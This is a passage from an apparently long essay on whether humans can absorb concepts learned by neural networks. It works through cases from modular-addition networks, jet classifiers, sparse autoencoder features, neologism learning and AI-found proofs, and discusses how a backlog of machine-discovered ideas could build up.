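score(*c*) = the sum, over several values of *k*, of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. The table gives some scores for 60 + 70, with all five waves at equal strength. (In the real network the strengths differ somewhat.)

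| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

A single wave does not clearly separate the right answer, 17, from every wrong one. With *k* = 14 alone, 25 would score 0.998, almost as high as 17, but the other waves lower its score. When all the waves are combined, 1 and 33 score highest of the 112 wrong answers, at only about half the score of 17.

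The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. When they deleted all the other frequencies, its performance improved slightly. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's also reduced the error, so the short formula performs slightly better than the network it describes.

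One line and five whole numbers thus summarize more than 200,000 weights. People can check the statement, use it and explain it with mathematics they already had. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains this unusual way of adding with little more than the idea of rotating points on a circle, which any student who has taken trigonometry can follow.

The task was also easy to interpret. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025), a later study of modular addition, explains that its authors chose such tasks because they already had a good idea of what a solution should look like. Microscope AI is meant for tasks where nobody has such an idea beforehand.

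### Translating a jet classifier

Particle physics is a harder test, because networks there have outperformed the methods physicists designed. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets. When a fast-moving W boson decays into two quarks, its jet usually has two dense cores, one for each quark, whereas a jet from an ordinary quark or gluon usually has one. Physicists tell the two kinds of jet apart with observables, which are quantities calculated from the jet, such as its mass.

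Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, compared six well-known observables with a network that was given each jet as a 32-by-32 image. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random W jet above a random ordinary jet, so guessing would score 0.5. The six observables together scored 0.9504 and the image network scored 0.9531. The gap is small but well outside the margin of error.

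To find out what the observables were missing, they collected pairs of jets that the network and the observables ranked in opposite orders. They then searched 7,545 candidate observables for the one that agreed best with the network on those pairs. The winner was:

the sum of *z*ₐ² *z*_b² *z*_c² *z*_d² √(*θ*ₐ_b *θ*_b_c *θ*ₐ_c *θ*ₐ_d) over all choices of four cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*

Each *z* is a cell's share of the jet's momentum, and each *θ* is the angle between two cells. If all the momentum lies in two spots, at least two of the cells *a*, *b* and *c* must be in the same spot, so the angle between them is zero and the whole product is zero. The observable therefore measures how far a jet departs from a two-core shape, and the squares give most of the weight to energetic particles. Physicists had overlooked observables of this kind.

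Adding this seventh observable raised the score to 0.9528, which matches the network's score within the margin of error. In a separate search, Faucett and colleagues started with only the jet's mass and momentum, added seven observables one at a time, and again reached 0.9528.

The network and the seven observables scored equally but still ranked about 3 percent of pairs differently, the same share as before the seventh was added, so the two methods are not identical. A different seventh observable would also have worked: the number of cells with energy in them, which physicists had used for years, gave a score of 0.9525. The search found a compact substitute for the network, which may or may not be the concept that the network uses.

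Two years later, Schwartz was unimpressed by this kind of translation. He argued that even if people can extract a few simple observables, "the machine always does better than these observables alone". He considered this gap in performance the key to the machine's power and expected the gap to grow.

"Always" was already too strong, because a network that Faucett and colleagues gave 488 observables scored 0.9535, slightly above their image network. But the image network was fairly easy to beat, since turning jets into coarse images and trimming off the faint parts discards information. Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022) provide better evidence against Schwartz in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*. They chose ten observables from more than 7,000 and matched the performance of much deeper networks at recognising W bosons and top quarks, with about a hundredth of the parameters.

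Other tests supported Schwartz's view. In *Resolving Extreme Jet Substructure* (2022), a transformer sorted jets into seven classes, some with as many as eight cores, and got 91.27 percent right. A network using 31 selected observables got 89.11 percent right, making about a quarter more mistakes. Using 299 observables raised this only to 89.23 percent. The missing information may lie in more complicated observables of the same family, which took too much computation to include.

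*The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2025) gives the most thorough translation. Its network distinguishes quark jets from gluon jets, a subtler task than spotting W bosons, and summarises each jet in 64 numbers. Five combinations of those numbers preserve almost all of the network's score of 0.902. The three most important combinations track properties that physicists have names for. The first tracks the number and variety of particles in the jet, and the next two track how widely the energy spreads and how evenly the particles share it.

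The translation still lost some performance. Seven known observables scored 0.884, and a one-line formula using five of them scored 0.874. The loss is larger at the strict settings that experiments often need. When each method is set to keep 30 percent of quark jets, the network's five combinations let through one gluon jet in 93, and the formula lets through one in 68. The formula also isn't unique, since five runs of the search produced five formulas that look quite different and score the same.

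However, the network's advantage over the formula nearly vanished on jets from a different simulation program. Vent and colleagues had trained the network on jets from Pythia. On jets from Herwig, both did worse, with the network scoring 0.804 and the formula 0.801. One plausible reading is that much of the network's advantage came from quirks of Pythia that the formula was too simple to pick up, rather than from physics.

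Physicists cannot dismiss small gaps on these grounds alone. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Top Taggers from JetClass to a Full-Simulation Z'→tt̄ Search* (Kumari and Sarkar, 2026) applied seven classifiers to a simulated search for a new particle. Some classifiers with similar overall scores differed by up to a factor of three in how clearly the particle would stand out. This supports Schwartz's point that a narrow margin can be valuable, even though people have sometimes closed it. It is hard to tell whether the margin is growing, because these studies used different tasks and measures.

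All these translations start from a network's outputs or its final summary of a jet. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) looked further inside a small transformer that recognises top quarks. A top quark's jet has three cores, but the network's activations matched observables for two cores better than those for three. They suggest that the network had learned to detect the W boson produced when a top quark decays, which is an easier problem. They also found that six of its sixteen attention heads, the parts that compare particles with one another, retained 97.3 percent of its score. However, guessing would retain about half, and about 4 percent of random sets of six heads did at least as well, so the result is less impressive than the percentage suggests.

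*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) likewise reports that three networks had largely rediscovered known observables. But in one of them, the importance of different parts of a jet followed a pattern with no direct counterpart in the standard literature. The paper proposes this pattern as a candidate for a new observable, though nobody has yet written a formula for it. It may belong to *M* − *H*, the concepts that machines have and people lack.

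### Feature dictionaries

Physicists could translate jet classifiers because they already had thousands of candidate observables to search. Nobody has such a list for a language model, whose concepts might concern anything people write about, so researchers train a second network to produce one.

Suppose a layer of the language model has a few thousand neurons, so that its activations form a long list of numbers, **x**. The second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns a much larger set of directions **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, each of length 1. For every **x**, it also calculates how strongly each direction is present, with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on that cannot be negative. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating strengths to make this quantity small:

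|**x** − (*f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …)|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and the constant *λ* sets the strength of this penalty.

A layer with two neurons can hold three features this way, for example with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are spaced evenly around a circle. The activations (−1, 1.74) are twice the second direction. They are also three times the second direction plus the other two, since the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2 for the first description and 5 for the second, so training tends towards the first. If only a few features are present at a time, a layer can hold far more of them than it has neurons.

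Once the dictionary is trained, researchers try to label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They can also turn a feature up artificially and see how the model's behavior changes. In the best-known attempt, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

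They built three dictionaries for the same layer of the same model:

| Entries in the dictionary | Entries that were never active | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

Only the tool changed from one row of the table to the next, so the growth in the table cannot be growth in the model's concepts. The table therefore does not show that the model has at least 12 million concepts, or that people could never learn them all.

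Larger dictionaries do find some concepts that smaller ones missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger the dictionary has to be to include it. By their estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion words or word fragments needs a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

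The rest of the growth comes from splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature where a larger one has several narrower ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added features supplied missing information, and others only gave a finer version of what was already there. The researchers also broke features down into smaller parts, for example dividing a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These results suggest that there may be no single correct dictionary size.

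There is also no single correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. In one example with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30 percent were shared. So a feature can be real, in the sense that turning it up changes what the model does, and still belong to only one of many ways to divide up the same activations.

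Testing whether larger models have more concepts requires comparing models of different sizes. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reconstruct their activations equally accurately. This is consistent with larger models having more concepts, but it is not a direct count of them. Larger models also have more neurons per layer, so they may need larger dictionaries simply because there is more to reconstruct.

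The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger dictionaries mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. The unexplained part could be noise, many rare concepts, or concepts that do not correspond to directions. The last would be the biggest problem for the precedent argument, because the method could never list such concepts.

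Labels for features don't yet explain what a model does with them. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features influence one another in a newer model. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each feature in a dictionary may have a short description, but a full account of the model would also need the connections between millions of features, and could be as unwieldy as the Linux kernel in Olah's comparison.

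### Do models converge on human concepts?

A long list would matter less if most of its entries were concepts that people already have. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a reason to expect this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but its effects on distant things depend almost entirely on a short summary, such as its temperature and pressure. The hypothesis is that most things can be summarised in this way, and that very different learners will find the same summaries. If so, most of a model's concepts should be ones that people already have or could easily learn.

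*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the related proposal that different networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they improve. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared each item's nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. If a vision model places a photograph of a beagle near photographs of other dogs, a language model that agrees with it should place the caption near captions about other dogs. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. However, the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours, and the paper leaves open how much of the shortfall from 1 is noise.

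Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported stronger agreement between models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text. Their method learned to convert one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. The converted embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But all of these models learned from human writing, so they may agree because their training data was similar.

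Modular addition is a cleaner test, since the networks are given only numbers and answers. The recurrent network in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* differs in design from a transformer but also adds with waves. So does the image generator in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which receives the numbers as pictures. The networks are less alike in the details. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the method from addition to other mathematical operations, found mixed evidence that networks learn the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues for a common method at a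 more abstract level, but mentions earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

These networks converged on a method that people don't normally use. To add 60 and 70 modulo 113, people add the numbers and subtract 113. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that people share their concepts. People can still learn the wave method easily, so they can master a concept they didn't already have. This fits the precedent argument better than the convergence hypotheses.

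Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow. They point to adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that look meaningless to people but completely alter a model's answer. They also argue that the gap could seem to narrow only while models were catching up with people, because a model that surpasses people at something must be doing something that people do not yet know how to do. This last claim is a little too strong, since a program such as KataGo may owe part of its advantage to faster calculation. Even so, their argument makes it unwise to rely on the gap closing by itself.

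### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts. A new word would remind people that a model's concept may differ from the human one, a difference that a familiar label such as "sentiment" hides. It would also be shorter than a paragraph of description, and people could combine it with other words.

Researchers can add a word to a language model by giving the model a new vocabulary entry with its own list of numbers. They put the word into requests and train only that list, so that the model becomes more likely to give one kind of response than another. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

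Two of the three experiments taught the model a human concept. In one, Google's model Gemma was asked for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, and it never produced the right length on the test questions. It succeeded much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69 percent chance within 10. A new word for variety greatly improved Gemma's chances.

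The third experiment tried to convey a concept from machine to human, rather than from human to machine. Gemma rated its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma wrote an elaborate tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this new sense, but refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely not "good". People learned from this that Gemma rates refusals low. The effect was modest, with average ratings of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

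In a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, using a new word moved the model 92 percent of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, had another model condense the replies into a description, and used that description in place of the word. The descriptions moved the model 83 percent of the way, so most of what it had learned could be put into ordinary English. Even the best single-word synonyms moved it only 39 percent of the way.

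Some of the synonyms worked on the model but made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "answer in one sentence". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request worked on Gemini, a different Google model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. The two models apparently share an association that few English speakers would guess. But testing the word showed that it stood for a familiar concept, brevity.

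The seven concepts were all human ones, so good descriptions of them do not show that a model could describe a concept that people lack. Another new word came closer to showing this. It stood for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to its usual ones, a property that people cannot easily judge by reading. Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent with only a few examples to imitate. But another model, rather than a person, learned the concept, as in the first stage of the AlphaZero study.

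Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They expect a new word to help only when the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows, as some of AlphaZero's ideas were for the chess grandmasters. Nobody has tried giving each of those ideas a name, but names might have let the grandmasters discuss the ideas with one another and with other players.

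## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases on the four questions. The last column gives the highest grade (checking, using, explaining or teaching) that people have reached.

| Case | Who found it | Shortest adequate statement | Derivation | Pace | Highest grade so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | People | A few lines | None from older physics | A year or two for specialists, about 25 years for ordinary physics students | Teaching, though physicists still dispute part of the explanation |
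| Non-Euclidean geometry | People | One changed postulate | Complete once Beltrami had translated it | About 40 years for leading geometers, about a century for routine teaching | Teaching |
| Statistical tests | People | One sentence | Complete for the theorems, disputed for their meaning | Standard in psychology within about 40 years | Using, for most of the people tested |
| New Go moves | Programs | None known for most moves | None beyond the program's continuations | Months to try them, a few years to play better | Using |
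| AlphaZero's chess concepts | A program | None known | Lines of play only | One short study | Using, some of the time |
| Jacobian counterexample | AI, working with a mathematician | Three formulas | None at first, then supplied by people | About two days | Explaining |
| 3-SAT refutation | AI | 18 pages | Complete | Days to weeks | Explaining |
| Riemann proof | AI, working with a mathematician | About 76,000 lines of code | Complete, but too long to follow | A day to check, explanation unfinished | Checking, for the whole proof |
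| Addition in a small network | A network | One formula and five numbers | None from the network, but trigonometry supplies one | One research project | Explaining |
| Jet classifiers | Networks | One or more formulas, often with some loss | None | Several years of studies | Explaining, in part |
| Features of a language model | A network | A short label each, for millions of features | None | Unfinished | Using, for some features |

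People found the ideas in the top three rows, and only those ideas have long been taught in university courses. But they are also much older than the rest. Quantum mechanics took about 25 years to become a normal part of a physicist's training, and AlphaGo's victory was only ten years ago, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of courses on machine-learned concepts.

The ideas that people can fully explain have all been stated in 18 pages or fewer and connected to mathematics that people already knew. But these are only a handful of cases, not chosen at random, and the example of statistics shows that a short statement with good mathematics behind it can still leave most users confused.

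### Who found the idea

The three revolutions are a biased sample, because people could only discover ideas that at least one person could grasp. Suppose a science has 1,000 useful ideas to discover, and people could grasp only 300 of them, even with a good explanation. They have discovered 60 so far, all from those 300. A historian who studies those 60 will find that people grasped every one.

Now suppose that a model finds 100 of the 1,000 ideas by a method that doesn't depend on what people can grasp. On average, people will be able to grasp 30 of these and will already know 6 of the 30. That leaves 94 new ideas, of which people could grasp 24, or about 26 percent. The historian's 100 percent is the chance that people can absorb an idea that a person discovered. For machine-learned concepts, we need the chance that people can absorb an idea that a machine discovered, which can be far lower.

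The historian would also have found a success rate of 100 percent if people could grasp 900 of the 1,000 ideas, or only 100. A perfect record is therefore no help in deciding which of these is true. (The rate of discovery might help a little, since people would run out of ideas sooner if they could grasp only 100.)

The illustration is probably too gloomy about today's models, which do not pick ideas at random. Language models learn from human writing, and the Riemann proof seems to consist largely of known mathematics. People may also have missed many ideas they could easily understand. In the illustration, 240 of the 300 graspable ideas are still undiscovered. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) discusses a sense of "alien" that means people are unlikely to discover an idea, and distinguishes this from being unable to grasp it. Once a machine has formulated an idea that people missed but can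 understand, they can test it and build on it like any other. Alpöge's map is a real example, since mathematicians had failed for decades to find a counterexample but could explain this one within about two days.

Defenders of the precedent argument have a good reply to the selection effect, which guarantees only that an idea's inventor could grasp it, not that anyone else could. Inventors are often exceptional people, yet quantum mechanics spread from a few of them to very large numbers of ordinary students. Suppose that only exceptional people could grasp 200 of the 300 ideas, and that people discovered the easy and hard ones at the same rate. Then about 40 of the 60 discoveries would have stayed within a small elite. Quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry did not, which is evidence that ideas can spread far beyond their inventors.

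Famous conceptual revolutions are a biased sample, because an idea that only ten specialists ever understood would hardly be famous as a revolution. Historians would get stronger evidence by starting with new ideas and counting how many spread. Even that would only show how often ideas spread from one person to many, whereas a concept inside a network has yet to be understood by anyone.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

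The physicist David Deutsch denies that any part of reality is beyond human understanding. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, we can use computers to help, as we have long used pencil and paper. He argues that the only other possible limit, a difference in kind that no equipment could overcome, doesn't exist because brains and computers are already universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that any other machine can. He compares believing in things that only superhuman minds could explain to believing in the supernatural.

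Some reply that people's limited time and memory restrict which theories they can entertain. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) compares how much a person can read with the size of a language model. Someone who read English nonfiction day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits of text. A model with 7 billion weights, which is very small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even when each weight is rounded to four bits. Reading the weights at the same speed would take seven years, and nobody could remember them.

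One of Deutsch's defenders answers that people can always create more memory. But storing something on paper is different from understanding it. Another participant points out that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so could in principle perform any computation, without knowing what it was for. A person who checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof by hand would be in much the same position. Universality therefore gives us reason to think that people can check any computation, given enough time, but not that they can explain it.

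Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is less convincing. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, on the grounds that natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction and not for understanding black holes. The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* had already described how a fact could be natural and still beyond human understanding. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, even though electrons are not supernatural.

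McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that something about matter needed explaining, but it could never think of atoms, so it would stay puzzled forever. McGinn believes that people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. But he admits that an earlier claim of this kind, by the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, now looks wrong. Locke thought that people would never have a true science of matter.

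Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses having an accurate theory of something with having an intuitive grasp of a theory. Either can occur without the other. Physicists can calculate how a particle behaves when the theory puts it in two places at once, even if none of them can picture it. Astronomers once had an excellent grasp of the false theory that the earth was at the centre of the universe. Feeling baffled by consciousness is therefore weak evidence that people will never have a true theory of it.

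Tools also change what people can work out. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out that nobody could model the climate in their head, but scientists can do it with mathematics, computers and one another's help. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago, saw that human brains had evolved for slow, medium-sized objects, and concluded that people would never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. Human brains have hardly changed since, but people developed both theories.

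Familiarity also helps with intuition. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners in quantum mechanics must trust the mathematics, while experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it. The same theory can also be written in several mathematical forms that suggest different mental pictures. They argue from cases like these that, because ideas that once seemed incomprehensible became more intuitive, today's baffling ideas may too. They call this version of the precedent argument an "optimistic meta-induction".

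The selection effect applies to this induction too. The imaginary anthropologists were wrong about the theories that people went on to discover. They may have been right about others, which nobody today could list because people haven't discovered them.

Boudry and colleagues also try to shift the burden of proof to anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond people. That person should have to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could help. This is a strong reply to McGinn, who claims to know that people will never understand certain things. It is less useful to someone who wants to rely on microscope AI and needs a positive reason to expect that people will understand what they see. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last, and they accept that some theories may eventually be too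 hard for anyone to grasp intuitively. If a new model arrives every few months, that growing effort may be as much of an obstacle as an absolute limit.

### Whether a machine can always teach what it understands

Physicists have had a similar argument about machines. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) adopted a standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists can understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who understands the rule for electron spin knows without calculating that a slight tilt leaves "up" almost certain and that a tilt of 90 degrees makes the odds even.

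Krenn and colleagues propose a test of machine understanding in which the machine explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both of them separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations, the machine counts as having understood the theory. Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine with true understanding should always be able to pass it on, even if it is far ahead of human experts.

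Schwartz replied that people may be unable to learn a machine's concepts, just as a cat can't learn calculus. Teachers can simplify physics for children because a child's brain is much like a Nobel laureate's, but a machine might differ from people far more than a child differs from a laureate. Physicists value symmetry and good notation partly because these break a theory into pieces small enough for human minds. Schwartz expects machines to need such aids less and perhaps to use more powerful concepts of their own.

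Krenn and colleagues give little argument for "always". If a student learns a theory from a machine, that is good evidence that the machine understood it, but a student who fails to learn it may be the one at fault. Insisting that a concept counts as understanding only if people can learn it would settle the dispute by definition, and a concept they couldn't learn would still be inside the network and affect what it does.

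Schwartz does not show that there are concepts people cannot learn either. He compares the parameters of language models with the synapses of animals, and predicts that the models will overtake people within a decade. Even if they do, a larger mind need not have concepts that a smaller one cannot learn. His examples of notation arguably support the opposite view. Richard Feynman's diagrams, for instance, let physicists do calculations that had been daunting, without any change to their brains.

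Krenn's later work partly supports both sides. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a program that designs physics experiments. In 2017 it revealed a new way to entangle photons, which means linking particles of light so that their measurement results are correlated. Researchers usually need weeks to understand a design like this. The group's later program, Theseus, draws its designs as simplified graphs, which physicists can usually understand at once. In one case they immediately saw why a solution worked and extended it to more complicated kinds of entanglement.

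The group had less success with gravitational-wave detectors, which are among the most sensitive instruments ever built. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades designing them. An AI system found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive. After half a year of analysis, Krenn and his colleagues could calculate what the designs would do but could not see why they worked. Krenn and Champion now say it is uncertain whether people will ever fully understand such solutions in the way a superhuman system does.

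Measuring how much understanding one agent passes to another might be more useful than arguing about whether it can always be passed on. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and…* proposes to improve the teaching test by adding a score for this. If people scored 60 percent on one machine-learned concept and 5 percent on another, researchers could look for the reason.

### Length, strangeness and derivation

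In several cases, length seems to be a bigger obstacle than strangeness. Quantum mechanics and the small network's way of adding are strange, but their rules are short and students can learn them. The Riemann proof draws mostly on established mathematics, but it is so long that nobody can yet explain all of it. Many features of a language model stand for familiar things, but there are millions of features and even more connections between them.

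Other cases do not fit this pattern. Statistical tests have short definitions, but people still misread them. AlphaZero's chess concepts are hard to classify because a few positions can illustrate one, but nobody has stated the general idea at any length. Length also doesn't seem to be the whole problem with the gravitational-wave detectors, since the physicists can calculate by hand what each design does.

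Length is also hard to separate from strangeness, because the length of a statement depends on the vocabulary available. Without the word "cosine" and the mathematics behind it, the one-line rule for electron spin would be far longer. An alien concept might therefore seem merely long, because we could describe it only with many familiar words. Theseus shortened its designs by drawing them as graphs, and a better vocabulary might do the same for the detectors. The Riemann proof is a clearer case of length alone, since most of its parts already have names, though its first step may contain something new.

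A derivation from accepted ideas is neither necessary, as quantum mechanics shows, nor enough, as the Riemann proof shows. It helps people more when it also makes clear which steps matter. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell" before they check the details. In a good proof, the important steps stand out from the routine ones, and human authors also tend to explain why they tried an approach and where else it might work. An AI system that has learned only to produce correct proofs may leave all this out, producing what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs. They mention DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose proofs for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad passed every check but contained redundant and inexplicable steps.

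*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to reproduce a machine's proof: compiling the code again, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the mathematical argument independently. Only reconstruction requires a person to understand the argument. Tao reconstructed Alpöge's map from the multiplication of polynomials. Dozens of people have compiled the Riemann proof, but nobody has reconstructed it.

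### When ideas arrive faster than people absorb them

Even if people could understand every machine-learned concept, they might not keep up. Tao expects unfinished work to pile up in mathematics as AI speeds up discovery more than explanation. A simple model shows how such a backlog grows:

backlog after *t* years = backlog at the start + (ideas arriving per year − ideas absorbed per year) × *t*

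Suppose models produce 200 important new ideas a year and people absorb 50. A backlog that starts at zero reaches 1,500 after ten years. If people deal with ideas in the order they arrive, an idea that arrives then will wait 30 years. If people absorb ideas twice as fast, the backlog after ten years is 1,000 and the wait is ten years. People would have to absorb ideas four times as fast to prevent a backlog.

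The past revolutions are a poor guide to this problem because physicists spent decades spreading one new theory through the universities, without having to deal with 200 others at the same time. But ideas can also arrive together, rather than one by one as in the model. Speyer's explanation with tangent lines covered an infinite family of counterexamples at once. If many machine-learned concepts share an explanation, people could clear much of the backlog at once.

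People could also skip most of the ideas, because only some of them matter for any particular decision. A doctor who uses a network to read scans doesn't need to know how it represents the hospital's logo, unless that affects the diagnosis. If only 10 of the 200 yearly ideas mattered, people could easily learn them all, since they can absorb 50 a year, but they would need to know which 10 to study.

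People would have to choose which ideas to study before understanding them, and they would make mistakes. Suppose that 10 out of 200 ideas a year matter, and that a test flags 90 percent of those but also 20 percent of the rest. It would flag 9 important ideas and 38 others, for a total of 47, which is just within people's capacity. At 400 ideas a year, the same test would flag 94, and the backlog would return. As with mammograms, most of the flagged ideas would be false alarms. The test would also miss one important idea in ten, which matters for a safety decision because the missed idea could be the reason the model is dangerous.

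Researchers can already run a rough test of this kind by deleting a pattern from a network and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. The test works best for behaviour they can trigger on demand, and less well for behaviour that occurs only in rare situations.

### Dividing the work

No single person has to understand everything. Boudry and colleagues remark that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does. The hundred or so mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups also worked this way. If 1,000 specialists each mastered one new concept every two years, together they would absorb 500 a year, more than enough for the invented example above.

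The specialists would then have to combine what they know. 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs, and a network may use the concepts in any pair together. Someone who has to decide whether a model is safe would also have to rely on specialists' reports about most of its concepts. Scientists routinely trust one another like this, but they can usually find a second specialist to check the first, and there might not be one when there are so many concepts to cover.

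The specialists also have to be trained. Klowden and Tao expect mathematicians to specialise more, with some proposing problems, others directing AI systems to solve them, and others interpreting the results. They also report that many students now turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework, and so get answers without developing skill or intuition. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a society without a community of trained people will have fewer who can tell when a proof is incomplete or when a formal statement has captured the wrong question. It calls relying on systems that nobody can follow "a dangerous bargain". So dividing the work would help most if universities kept training people to do by hand what machines can do faster.

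### Learning from AI explanations

The most hopeful response to the backlog is that AI can explain its own discoveries. Krenn and Champion call for a "Teacher AI" that would answer questions, draw diagrams, set exercises and keep track of what the student has understood. They point out that we find out what another person knows by talking to them, not by examining their neurons. A deceptive model would be a poor teacher, but students could often check what they had learned about a physics discovery by experiment or calculation.

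People are bad at judging whether an explanation has worked. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a classic study by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people thought they knew how bicycles and zippers work until they had to explain them in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues, in which users who had seen explanations of an AI model felt they understood it but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

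This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to explain the decisions of AI systems, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The written explanations raised people's trust and their ratings of their own understanding. The gains were just as clear among the 75 people who passed an attention check. But because these were self-ratings, people may have felt they understood more without having learned anything.

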